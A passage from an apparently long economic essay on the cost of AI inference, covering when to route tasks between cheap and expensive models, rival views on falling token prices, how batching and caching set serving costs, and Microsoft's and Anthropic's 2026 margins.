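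(p₂ − p₁)(V + L) > c₂ − c₁

A more expensive model is worth using when the gain in the success rate, multiplied by V + L, exceeds the extra cost. V and L are added because each additional success brings in V and avoids L. For example, a model that costs 10 cents more and raises the success rate from 90 to 95 per cent is worth using when V + L is above $2.

The rule is stricter than the advice to "route by difficulty", because it depends on how much better the expensive model does on a given kind of task. Suppose an employee submits a claim with an illegible receipt, and the cheap and expensive models each settle such claims correctly 30 per cent of the time. The claim is difficult, but the company would gain nothing by paying more.

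The rule compares only two models, and a company should also consider using neither. If it can leave a task undone at no loss, using a model makes sense only when p(V + L) is greater than L + c. With V at $2 and L at $98, the model has to succeed more than 98 per cent of the time. The rule also assumes that failure costs the same whichever model causes it, but Nadella's warning about insider risk suggests that a more capable model may be able to do more damage when it goes wrong.

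### One thousand claims

In another invented example, a company has 1,000 claims to settle, 900 easy and 100 hard. A small model costs 2 cents a claim and correctly settles 99 per cent of the easy claims and 59 per cent of the hard ones. A large model costs 40 cents a claim and correctly settles 99 per cent of the easy claims and 79 per cent of the hard ones.

Using the small model for everything costs $20 and gives 950 correct settlements. Using the large model for everything costs $400 and gives 970. If the company could identify the hard claims perfectly and send only those to the large model, it would also get 970, for $58, about a seventh of the $400. The extra $342 for using the large model on everything goes to easy claims, where it does no better than the small one.

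On a hard claim, the large model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points for an extra 38 cents, so it is worth using if V + L is above $1.90. A company that compared the two models only on the whole batch would see $380 of extra cost for 20 extra successes, or $19 each. If V + L were $10, the company would be right not to use the large model for every claim, but it might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't worth using even on hard ones.

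A real router has to judge how hard a claim is before anyone knows the result. Suppose it misses a quarter of the hard claims and sends them to the small model. The total cost falls to $48.50 and the number of correct settlements to 965. The last three columns show what the company gains after costs and losses, for three combinations of V and L:

| Policy | Cost | Correct | V = $1, L = $0 | V = $2, L = $8 | V = $20, L = $80 |
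|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model for all | $20.00 | 950 | $930.00 | $1,480.00 | $14,980.00 |
| Large model for all | $400.00 | 970 | $570.00 | $1,300.00 | $16,600.00 |
| Perfect routing | $58.00 | 970 | $912.00 | $1,642.00 | $16,942.00 |
| Router that misses a quarter | $48.50 | 965 | $916.50 | $1,601.50 | $16,451.50 |

When little depends on each claim, the small model should handle everything, and even a perfect router wastes money. In the middle case, routing is clearly best, and the router's mistakes cost the company only about $40. In the last case, using the large model for everything is better than using the imperfect router. The router saves $351.50 but produces five fewer successes than the large model, so it is the worse choice once V + L is above $70.30. If both models were ten times cheaper, that threshold would fall to $7.03. The case for routing therefore depends on inference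 staying expensive relative to the value of the work.

A company with high stakes can improve the result by setting the router to send more claims to the large model. When V + L is $100, sending a hard claim to the small model loses $19.62 on average, while sending an easy claim to the large model wastes 38 cents. The company could therefore accept about 50 unnecessary uses of the large model to avoid sending one hard claim to the small model.

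It could also avoid predicting difficulty altogether. *Equilibrium Price Dispersion* (Burdett and Judd, 1983) describes Stigler's model as nonsequential search, in which the buyer decides in advance how many quotes to get. A buyer who can stop at the first good price does better. In the example with the $100 range, getting four quotes leads to an average total of $36 above the bottom price, including the $16 spent on searching. Accepting the first price within about $28 of the bottom reduces that total to about $28.

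The equivalent for AI is to run the small model first, check its answer and pass only the failures to the large model. In the claims example, the small model fails on 50 claims, and passing those on brings the total cost to $40. That is $18 less than perfect routing, with at least as many claims settled correctly. But this assumes the check is accurate and free. If checking costs more than 1.8 cents a claim, perfect routing is cheaper. Programmers can often check code by running it, but a wrongly settled claim may look just like a correct one.

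### What a company has to find out

The buyer in Stigler's model doesn't know which seller is cheapest but does know how widely prices vary, and so can work out when to stop searching. Stigler admitted that a buyer in a "wholly new market" lacks this knowledge and can't tell how much searching is rational. Michael Rothschild took up that problem in a 1974 article on searching when the distribution of prices is unknown (cited in Baye, Morgan and Scholten, *Information Search and Price Dispersion*, 2006). A company that has never used AI to settle claims is in such a market. To apply the rule, it has to estimate p₁ and p₂ by testing.

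How much testing the company needs depends on the stakes. For the hard claims, 100 test cases per model would be enough to show that the large model is better, since the gap is 20 points and the margin of error is about 12. The tokens would cost $42. For the easy claims, if V + L is $100, an improvement of only 0.38 percentage points would justify using the large model. Measuring a difference that small would take more than 5,000 easy claims per model if the models were tested on separate claims, and somebody would have to establish the correct answer to every one. When the stakes are higher, a smaller improvement justifies the price of a stronger model, so it takes more testing to show that the model isn't worth it.

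What the company learns also goes out of date. Stigler thought large price differences lasted mainly because "knowledge becomes obsolete". If the cheapest seller always stayed the cheapest, a buyer would need to search only once. The correlation between Chevrolet dealers' price rankings in February and August 1959 was only 0.33, and for Ford dealers it was zero. A company choosing among AI models faces similar shifts whenever a supplier releases a model or changes a price.

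Nadella's emphasis on evals is most convincing here. The success rates go out of date, but the company can reuse the test claims and their correct answers for as long as its own rules stay the same. Once it has paid for them, it can test each new model for little more than the price of the tokens.

Keeping up still takes some staff time, which favours companies with many similar tasks. Suppose each round of testing and adjustment costs $500 and the results stay valid for three months. In the middle case of the table, perfect routing earns $162 more per 1,000 claims than using the small model for everything. Over three months, a company with 1,000 claims a month gains $486, just short of the $500 cost, while one with 10,000 a month gains $4,860.

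Stigler expected specialist firms to start collecting and selling price information as a market grew, and noted that buyers can save effort by comparing what they have found. Publishers of AI benchmarks, standard tests that anyone can use to compare models, already do something similar. Their scores can help a company decide which models to try, but they don't measure how often a model will settle that company's own claims correctly. Companies in the same industry could spend less on measuring this if they shared their evals. But Nadella regards private evals as a source of competitive advantage, so his advice discourages sharing them.

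Diminishing returns are also less certain for intelligence than for price search, where Stigler could prove them. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and has the same chance of success at each. Raising that chance from 80 to 90 per cent lifts the success rate for the whole task from 11 to 35 per cent. Raising it from 90 to 99 per cent, a slightly smaller improvement, lifts the success rate from 35 to 90 per cent. Returns on long tasks can therefore grow for some time before they shrink. They do shrink on short tasks that models already do well, which are the tasks Nadella mostly writes about.

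Finally, Stigler assumed that every seller offered the same product, so the buyer only had to discover the price. He deliberately left out the search for quality, which he thought was harder to analyse. A company that follows Nadella's advice can look up the price of tokens, and it spends nearly all of its effort judging the quality of the results.

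## Two rival views: inference will become negligible, and the strongest model is worth its price

Nadella's method of testing models and routing tasks between them takes a lot of work. Some people expect inference to become so cheap that this work will save almost nothing. Others think tokens are already so cheap compared with the labour they replace that a company should use the best model it can get, regardless of price. The two views are compatible, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made arguments for both.

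### Too cheap to meter

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". That decline applies to what existing models can do, so the newest model may still cost as much as the last one did, or more.

At that rate, the 10 cents that the hypothetical claims company pays to settle a claim would fall to 1 cent after a year and a tenth of a cent after two, which is what server time costs for the conventional program in the same example. Altman compared his rate with Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months. A hundredfold improvement would take about ten years at that pace.

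In *The Gentle Singularity*, published four months later, Altman predicted that as data centre production becomes automated, "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand such queries costs about 3.4 cents. An agent can make dozens of requests in one task, so its electricity would cost more, but still very little compared with a person's time. The forecast depends on machines taking over much of the work of building data centres and chip factories, which is a much bigger assumption than a few more years of falling prices.

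"Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp," the essay concludes. In July 2025, Altman said OpenAI appeared to be about to deliver it (Fortune, 2025). Taken literally, the phrase means that sellers would not charge by use, because measuring it would be more trouble than it was worth. Software companies were in that position when they adopted per-seat pricing, free tiers and bundles, and they could return to all three. They would still pay for inference, as they pay for bandwidth and storage, but nobody would ask what each request had achieved. Altman doesn't spell out this consequence for software companies. He comes closest when he compares AI with the transistor, which ended up in almost everything while people stopped thinking about it.

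The software developer jyn (2026) makes the argument in more detail in *tokens too cheap to meter*. jyn expects language models to become part of computing infrastructure within a year or two, models as good as today's best to run on ordinary hardware in three to six years, and tokens to be as cheap as electricity within the decade. The hardware forecast would matter most to a software company, because customers would then run the model on their own machines and pay for the electricity, as buyers of boxed software did.

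Altman's statements in 2026 are harder to reconcile. In March he told an infrastructure conference that intelligence would be a utility and that "people buy it from us on a meter", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. TeamDay's *Sam Altman*, a summary of one of his talks, still lists "too cheap to meter" as OpenAI's guiding principle, along with a claimed thousandfold fall in cost in about 16 months. By June he was conceding that token costs were a problem for customers, according to the headline of Morales (2026), *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*.

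These statements can all be true if use grows quickly. Altman predicted that the price of inference would fall but never promised small bills, and he had written in 2025 that lower prices "lead to much more use". Electricity, his own comparison, is cheap per unit but still metered because some customers use so much more than others. Inference will become a minor expense only if its price falls faster than each customer's use rises.

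### What makes the cost fall

Better chips are the most familiar cause. The energy efficiency of AI processors doubles about every two years, according to data that jyn cites from the research group Epoch AI.

Suppliers also get more tokens out of the chips they have, which lowers the cost of each token. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes several methods. The company spreads requests so that no machine sits idle while another has a queue. It stores and reuses the results of processing text, which helps with agents because they resend the same instructions and history at every step. It also uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which takes less time than writing them one by one.

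OpenAI used its GPT-5.6 Sol model for some of this engineering. Sol rewrote the core code that runs on the processors, as part of an effort that cut serving costs by 20 per cent, and its experiments on the drafting model made token generation more than 15 per cent more efficient. If better models keep finding savings like these, costs could fall faster. This is probably the best reason to expect costs to keep falling after engineers have made the obvious improvements.

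A third cause is that small models keep catching up with large ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers, then serves customers with the small model, which needs less computing for every token. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella said that Microsoft builds its models without distillation but uses a form of it at the very end, drawing on OpenAI's technology, to improve their performance. Developers also save computing with mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only the parts of a model that an input needs. jyn cites research in which such a design let a model match one about seven times its size.

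Altman's tenfold rate depends heavily on this catching up. A doubling every two years makes chips about 1.4 times as efficient each year. jyn puts the yearly gain from serving software at 10 to 50 per cent. Even at 50 per cent, chips and software together give a factor of about 2.1. The remaining factor of nearly five has to come each year from cheaper models and lower profit margins.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that the company's small model Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6 per cent of the cost per task. OpenAI also cut Luna's price by 80 per cent in the announcement, which quotes an executive at the coding company Replit calling it "the closest we've come to intelligence too cheap to meter".

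Competition then determines how much of the saving reaches customers. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, argues that many models are now good enough to replace one another and that programmers can switch between them with a toggle. He notes that without the 80 per cent cut, Luna would have done worse than a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (Axios, 2026) also describes cheap Chinese open-weight models as putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Two weeks before the cut, Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, reported that Altman was considering a 75 per cent price reduction for OpenAI's flagship model.

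Competition can push prices down to marginal cost, as it did with telephone directories on disk, but not below it for long, because a seller with no margin left can cut prices again only if its costs fall. Costs also seem to have fallen in 2026. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model took less computing to serve than the previous model, and OpenAI credited better inference and caching when it halved prices again in September, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026).

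### Use the best model and spend freely

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, compares the cost of tokens with staff pay. In a podcast recorded at Nvidia's conference in March 2026, he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 of tokens, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"*. He likened such an engineer to a chip designer who insists on using paper and pencil instead of design software.

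Huang also wants Nvidia to give its engineers tokens worth about half their salary (Angelo, 2026, *Jensen Huang thinks $1 trillion won’t be enough to meet AI demand*), and has said this could make them ten times as productive. Asked whether Nvidia was spending around $2 billion a year on tokens for its engineers, he replied "We're trying to", according to 3DTested's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia engineers should use AI tokens*. Particle.news' *Jensen Huang Pushes Token Budgets for Engineers* reports that Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, expects token budgets to spread to legal and sales staff. Huang stands to gain from higher token spending because Nvidia sells the chips that produce the tokens, but his reasoning should still be judged on its merits.

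Suppose a worker costs $75 an hour, or $1.25 a minute, and the strongest model costs $10 more per task than a cheap one. The company breaks even if the strongest model saves the worker eight minutes per task, and comes out $2.50 ahead if it saves ten. A $10 difference is large for this market. At the September prices that Woolf lists, generating 200,000 tokens costs $10 with OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra and 10 cents with GPT-6 Luna.

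The ten minutes can be an average. If a mistake takes 100 minutes to fix and the stronger model prevents one such mistake in every ten tasks, it saves ten minutes per task, even though the worker notices no difference on the other nine. A company that looks only at typical tasks will therefore undervalue the stronger model.

OpenAI already sells a service that makes sense only on this reasoning. Its "Fast mode" runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price, without improving the answers. If a $4 task takes 25 minutes at normal speed, the customer can pay another $4 to have it in ten. That saves $18.75 of a worker's time if the worker would otherwise have spent it waiting.

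Choosing a model also takes time. Two minutes spent choosing costs $2.50, so when the difference in price is smaller than that, it is cheaper to always use the best model. This argument is strong for skilled people whose tasks vary from hour to hour, but weak for a company settling a million similar claims, because it can choose once and apply the choice to all of them.

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, suppose a $75-an-hour worker needs 20 minutes to correct each mistake. Using the large model instead of the small one for every claim costs an extra $380 and saves $500 of labour, but sending only the hard claims to the large model saves the same $500 for an extra $38. With the imperfect router, using the large model for every claim is better only if a mistake takes more than about 56 minutes to correct.

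Huang's budget raises a similar problem. An engineer who earns $500,000 and uses $250,000 of tokens costs $750,000, so the tokens are worth buying if they let the engineer do the work of more than one and a half people. Suppose, for illustration, that the first $25,000 of tokens doubles the engineer's output and the next $225,000 raises it to 2.3 times the original. The budget as a whole looks excellent because it buys $650,000 of extra work for $250,000. But the last $225,000 buys only $150,000 of work, so the company would be $75,000 better off without it.

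Altman's *Three Observations* gives a reason to think stronger models might be worth their higher price. It says that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in intelligence costs a fixed multiple of the one before. It also says that the value of these steps grows faster than exponentially. If successive steps cost $1, $10 and $100 and are worth $2, $40 and $2,000, each returns more per dollar than the last. Altman offered no evidence for this there, and he was writing about AI's value to society as a whole, including faster science. A company that settles trade claims doesn't collect the value of a new drug, so Nadella could be right about the claims even if Altman is right about the economy.

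### Where they part from Nadella

Someone who expects the cost of inference to become negligible can accept nearly everything Nadella says about the present. His point that a trade claim doesn't get harder when a better model comes out even supports their view, because if the task stays the same and the ability it needs gets cheaper every year, a company can wait for prices to fall. In the earlier example, a company with 10,000 claims a month saves $10,260 over three months by routing instead of using the large model for everything. If prices fell tenfold each year, the same saving would be about $103 after two years, much less than the $500 cost of one round of testing. Nadella agrees that costs are falling, but he treats their changing "by the day" as a reason to keep optimising.

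People who favour the strongest model agree with Nadella that a company should start with it, but see less reason to switch to a cheaper one later. In 凤凰网科技's translation, *纳德拉：AI竞争的下半场，赢家不是用AI最多的企业* (2026), Nadella ends his essay by predicting that the companies that get the most value from intelligence will win, not those that use the most of it. Huang's $250,000 is a target for use, but he could answer that nobody can measure an engineer's output precisely and that very low use is at least a warning sign. AI laboratories have as much to gain from free spending as Nvidia does, yet OpenAI's advice to businesses in July was close to Nadella's. It told them to decide on the outcome, then use evaluations to find where more intelligence "materially improves the result".

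They disagree on four questions:

| Question | Nadella | Inference will become negligible | The strongest model is worth its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the cost of inference? | Large enough to change how companies sell and buy software | Noticeable now, but temporary | Small beside the labour and errors it replaces |
| Where is the cost heading? | Down for each outcome, while companies find more uses | Down towards the price of electricity | Of little importance while labour costs far more |
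| How much does a more capable model add? | Little on many well-defined tasks | Little, once a cheap model can do the task | Usually enough to cover the extra price |
| Can companies measure outcomes? | Yes, with their own evals | Perhaps, but it will rarely be worth the trouble | Often too roughly to justify using a cheaper model |

Nadella needs a favourable answer to all four questions, and the last two are connected. A company that can't measure its outcomes can't tell what a stronger model adds to its own work, even if the answer is clear for other companies.

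## What it costs to serve one more AI request

Nadella and the people who disagree with him all accept that inference costs something. Whether it costs enough to matter depends on how the chips run the model, and above all on how many requests they process at once. A token can cost a supplier 80 times as much at one moment as at another, even with the same model on the same machines.

### How the chips produce an answer

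A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which its developer sets during training. When a request arrives, the system splits the prompt into tokens and runs them through the model together. Besides the user's question, the prompt usually includes the seller's instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. Chips process the prompt efficiently because they can work on thousands of tokens in parallel, so the speed of this stage depends mainly on how fast they calculate.

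Writing the answer is slower because the model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again (or, in a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that the token needs). Fetching takes much longer than calculating, so a chip serving a single user spends most of its time waiting for data.

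The system also keeps a key-value cache in the chips' memory. This cache holds intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation, so the system doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. That saves a lot of calculation, but the cache grows with the conversation, and the chips have to read it for every token they write.

Suppliers reduce the cost by serving many users in one batch. The chips fetch the parameters once and use them to generate the next token of every conversation in the batch, with only the cache kept separate for each conversation.

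A hypothetical system of eight chips runs a model whose parameters fill 100 gigabytes. Together the chips can fetch 25,000 gigabytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes 4 milliseconds, and a single user gets about 250 tokens a second. If 100 users share the batch, each with a 2,500-token conversation and a 0.25-gigabyte cache, fetching the caches adds 1 millisecond to each pass. The system then makes 200 passes a second and writes 100 tokens on each, or 20,000 tokens a second. Each user's text appears a fifth more slowly, but the system produces 80 times as much text.

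### The cost of a million tokens

If each chip costs $3 an hour, the eight cost $24. At 20,000 tokens a second they write 72 million tokens an hour:

$24 ÷ 72 = $0.33 per million tokens

Few systems stay that busy all day. People send more requests in working hours than at night, and a supplier needs spare capacity for sudden peaks. At an average load of 40 per cent, the chips produce 28.8 million tokens an hour and still cost $24, or $0.83 per million tokens. If electricity costs $0.80 an hour, it accounts for only about 1 cent per million tokens at full load. Nearly all the rest of the cost is for equipment and buildings.

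These inputs are assumptions that make the arithmetic easy. Microsoft and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, report their spending as totals, so nobody can work out the cost of a token from them, but their prices are public. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, lists prices per million tokens for three Claude models: $2 for reading and $10 for writing with Sonnet 5.5, $4 and $20 with Opus 5.5, and $10 and $50 with Fable 5.1. Writing costs five times as much as reading for all three, which fits the way the chips work.

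The $20 for Opus is about 24 times the $0.83 in the example, but the difference is not a measure of profit. A frontier model is probably much larger than the invented one, its users often have longer conversations, and Anthropic has to recover the cost of training. The example is more useful for showing what affects the cost than for estimating any company's actual cost.

### Why some requests cost far more

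Long conversations are expensive because their caches take up a lot of memory. The table assumes the same eight chips, with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. The parameters take up 100 gigabytes, which leaves 540 for the caches.

| Conversations in the batch | Length of each, in tokens | Tokens written per second | Cost per million written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | about 250 | about $27 |
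| 100 | 2,500 | 20,000 | $0.33 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 4,167 | $1.60 |
| 54 | 100,000 | 2,109 | $3.16 |

At 50,000 tokens, the chips spend five times as long fetching caches as fetching parameters. At 100,000 tokens, only 54 conversations fit in memory, so fewer users share each pass. The cost per token is nearly ten times that of short conversations, not counting the cost of reading the longer text.

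Many models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The user may see only a summary of it, or nothing, but the chips still have to generate every token. A 300-token answer that follows 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning requires eleven times as many generated tokens as the same answer without it. Nadella says he now chooses an effort level instead of a model, and that setting mostly controls how much reasoning the model does.

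Agents add to the cost by calling the model repeatedly. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents and takes 20 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the record of its work. The agent resends the whole record at every step, so the model reads 580,000 tokens in total, even though the final record is only 50,000 tokens long. If the model writes 500 tokens a step, the task costs $2.52 at Opus 5.5's prices, including $2.32 for reading. Doubling the number of steps to 40 more than triples the reading, to 1.96 million tokens.

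Suppliers can avoid much of this by keeping the cache between steps. Anthropic charges less for text it can reuse, according to Sacra. If reused text costs a tenth of the normal price, the 20-step task costs about 60 cents. This saving explains why engineers work so hard on caching, but 60 cents is still a lot for a company that charges $20 a month.

Some customers run hundreds of agents at the same time. Sacra describes a project in which Anthropic had about 950 agents search biological data for 21 hours, using 210 million tokens. At Opus 5.5's list prices, those tokens would cost between $840, if all were input, and $4,200, if all were output. At the invented system's $0.33 per million tokens, they would cost about $70.

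### Whether inference is a marginal cost at all

When the invented system runs at 40 per cent load, one more request joins a batch that the chips would have processed anyway, and the extra electricity costs at most about 1 cent per million tokens. The traditional view that software has no marginal cost is therefore still nearly right for a supplier with idle chips.

When the chips are full, one more request delays or displaces another job and costs whatever the displaced job would have earned. If a paying customer would have bought a million tokens for $10, giving them to a free user costs the supplier $10, even though its electricity bill hasn't changed. Microsoft was in this position in October. In its *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief financial officer Amy Hood said that demand still exceeded supply and that Microsoft had allocated to customers the capacity it freed by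 using its chips more efficiently.

A supplier that runs short of computing can also rent more at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. In its share-offering documents, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. It said the short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50 per cent, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion under those contracts, and the saving would have turned the loss into a profit. In that quarter, at least, additional capacity cost Anthropic more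 than the capacity it already had.

Over several years, suppliers can build or rent whatever capacity they need. The cost of serving a permanent increase in use then includes a share of the cost of new chips, buildings and power supply, including the hours when they stand idle. In the example, that is $0.83 per million tokens rather than 1 cent. Timing matters here too, because only requests at busy times force a supplier to buy more chips. This is probably one reason Anthropic discounts batch processing for customers who don't need an immediate response.

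This long-run cost is the relevant one for Nadella's letter because he is writing about the economics of software, or how companies design products, set prices and plan investment over years. The cost of electricity alone is too small to support his claim, and the cost of displacing other computing jobs would disappear if suppliers built too many data centres. Microsoft is clearly planning for growth in use. On the July call, Nadella said the company had added another gigawatt of capacity in the June quarter and remained on track to roughly double its total capacity in two years.

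However, long-run costs limit how far prices fall only while suppliers are still deciding whether to expand. A supplier that plans for growth may later find that most of its costs are fixed. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months and about half of the total before 2031. If demand falls short, Anthropic will still owe most of the money, and any price above the cost of electricity will be better than leaving the chips idle. Rivals with the same problem could then push prices down towards electricity costs, as happened with telephone directories on disk.

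A software company that rents a model doesn't face this complication. It pays the supplier's price for every token, whether or not the supplier has idle chips, so inference is a marginal cost for it. OpenAI is partly in the same position. Citing accounts that became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft. The same request can therefore add to OpenAI's costs while costing Microsoft only the electricity.

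The seller can also shift the cost to the user by running the model on the user's computer. On the October call, Nadella said that new PCs could run "last year's frontier models on your laptop" and that Microsoft saw an opportunity to make more intelligence "effectively unmetered". The software company would pay nothing for each request run this way, as with boxed software.

### What happens to a flat price

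Suppose a software company charges $20 a month for a seat. Ordinary costs such as storage and support come to $1 per seat, and each AI request costs 1 cent. A user who makes 100 requests a month costs the company $2, leaving $18. A user who makes 5,000 costs $51, so the company loses $31.

The company breaks even at 1,900 requests, or about 86 a day over 22 working days. Few people would type that many questions, but an agent that calls the model 20 times per task would exceed that number with five tasks a day.

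The average hides the problem until heavy use becomes fairly common:

| Share of users making 5,000 requests | Average cost per seat | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | 90% |
| 1 in 25 | $3.96 | 80% |
| 1 in 10 | $6.90 | 66% |
| 1 in 4 | $14.25 | 29% |

With one heavy user in 25, the company still has the margin of a good cloud software business, even though it loses money on each heavy user. If the share rises to one in four, most of that margin disappears, even with the same price and no new customers.

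If each request cost a quarter of a cent, the 5,000 requests would cost $12.50, and the heavy user would become profitable. But a flat price gives that user no reason to stop at 5,000, and an agent can use up the saving by taking more steps.

Anthropic's prices follow this logic. According to Sacra, its $20 Pro plan has a usage limit, heavier users can pay $100 or $200 a month for a higher one, and its self-service enterprise plan charges $20 a seat plus the normal price of the tokens the customer uses. In the first nine months of 2026, 79 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from usage charges and 21 per cent from subscriptions. Microsoft started with subscriptions but is also moving towards charging for usage. By July it had added usage charges to GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, and to Cowork, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that carries out longer tasks.

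### Microsoft's costs and margins

Established software companies had high margins before they sold AI, so their accounts can show whether inference has changed those margins much. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, shows that cost of revenue rose 21 per cent in the year to June 2026, from $87.8 billion to $106.4 billion. Revenue grew by 18 per cent, so the gross margin fell from 68.8 to 67.9 per cent. These figures exclude the cost of training AI models, which Microsoft counts as research and development.

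A fall of less than one percentage point hardly suggests a new kind of economics, but Microsoft's businesses moved in different directions. The last column below divides each business's increase in cost by its increase in revenue:

| Business | Gross margin, 2025 | Gross margin, 2026 | Extra cost per extra dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and Business Processes | 81.4% | 82.1% | 14 cents |
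| Intelligent Cloud | 62.2% | 58.0% | 56 cents |
| More Personal Computing | 53.8% | 56.6% | revenue fell |
| Whole company | 68.8% | 67.9% | 37 cents |

Results from Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment, which includes Azure, support Nadella's argument. The segment's costs rose by 44 per cent and its revenue by 30 per cent, and Microsoft attributed the extra cost to AI infrastructure for growing customer demand. Each added dollar of revenue brought 56 cents of added cost, whereas the average cost per dollar of revenue the year before was 38 cents. Some of the added cost was for work other than inference, since Azure customers also rent computers to store data, run ordinary programs and train models. Microsoft also says the segment's margin fell partly because Azure made up more of its sales.

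More Personal Computing, which covers Windows and Xbox, made the company-wide figure look better. Its costs fell by 7 per cent because Microsoft sold less hardware, which has nothing to do with AI.

The office business is harder to fit into Nadella's account. Productivity and Business Processes, which contains Microsoft 365 and its Copilot, LinkedIn and the Dynamics business programs, is the part of Microsoft closest to traditional software. Microsoft says that in the year to June 2026 it spent more on infrastructure to support growth in Copilot seats and use. The segment's margin still rose because efficiency gains elsewhere in Microsoft 365 more than covered that spending. Inference was therefore a noticeable cost, but too small to reduce the margin. That could change if customers start running agents all day, and the segment's average margin would not show losses on individual Copilot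 customers.

The pattern continued in Microsoft's most recent results, for the quarter to September. Revenue was $92.3 billion and operating income was $45.9 billion, according to its earnings release, *FY27 Q1*. On the October call, Hood gave a gross margin of 68 per cent for the company and 66 per cent for Microsoft Cloud. The cloud margin was one point higher than in the June quarter but lower than a year earlier. Hood attributed the year-on-year fall to Azure's growing share of sales and said that margins on individual products, mainly in Azure, had improved.

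For the December quarter, Hood forecast that cost of revenue would grow by 26 to 27 per cent and revenue by 18 to 19 per cent. The middle of her forecast implies a gross margin of about 66 per cent. The forecast costs include an estimate for a voluntary exit offer to employees, so AI doesn't account for the whole difference between the growth rates.

Microsoft also spends far more on equipment than its margins yet reflect. Capital spending was $45.2 billion in the September quarter. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*), but suppliers delivered some of the capacity late. Roughly three quarters of the spending, or about $34 billion, was on short-lived equipment such as processors. If accountants spread that over a useful life of five years, one quarter's purchases will add $6.8 billion a year to Microsoft's costs, however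 much customers use the equipment. Some of that will count as research spending, and the rest will count as cost of revenue and reduce the gross margin unless revenue grows fast enough to cover it.

### Microsoft's efficiency claims

On the July call, Nadella reported that throughput for Copilot workloads, meaning how much work Microsoft's machines do in a given time, had quadrupled since the start of the year. In October he reported a further rise of over 50 per cent in one quarter. If both figures measure the same thing, throughput has grown sixfold, enough to cut the invented system's cost from 33 cents per million tokens to less than 6. Higher throughput also gives Microsoft spare capacity without having to buy it. Hood said that such gains let Microsoft grow revenue "without spending additional costs".

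Nadella has also claimed savings from replacing a large model with a smaller one built for the job. In July, he said that Microsoft's own speech model had cut the cost of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, by 89 per cent in Dynamics 365, and that an image model had cut it by up to 84 per cent in PowerPoint. In October, he said that a security model was handling over 40 per cent of the scans in one of Microsoft's tools at 18 per cent lower cost per scan. He also said that Copilot Fusion, which combines several models for programming work, matches the quality of a frontier model and costs up to 77 per cent less.

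These savings are Microsoft's own figures, and Nadella gave few of the starting costs. An 89 per cent cut is important if a call used to cost 50 cents but trivial if it cost a tenth of a cent. Savings quoted as "up to" a figure describe the best case. The range from 18 to 89 per cent suggests that savings depend heavily on the task, which is consistent with Nadella's argument for matching models to tasks. But the largest cuts also support the view that inference costs will become negligible, since a cost that falls by nine tenths in one step may soon be too small to be worth managing.

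Some of Microsoft's figures measure electricity use instead. In October, Nadella said that Microsoft's Maia 200 chip was delivering up to 1.7 times more tokens per watt in Teams and Copilot. Electricity is only about a thirtieth of the cost in the example, so getting 1.7 times as many tokens from the same power would lower the total cost by between 1 and 2 per cent. The gain matters more where a data centre can't get a larger power supply, because it can then serve more customers with the power it has.

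### Anthropic, OpenAI and the companies that buy from them

Anthropic sells little besides AI, so it has no office software to raise its overall margin. In the third quarter of 2026, its computing and infrastructure expense was $9.86 billion on revenue of $16.96 billion, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. Between the two quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and this expense rose by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each added dollar of revenue.

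Sacra cautions that the expense includes spending beyond serving customers and doesn't establish a gross margin, so these figures don't measure the cost of inference. An AI developer uses much of its computing to train models and run experiments. A large training run in one quarter would raise the figure even if the cost of answering a request had fallen.

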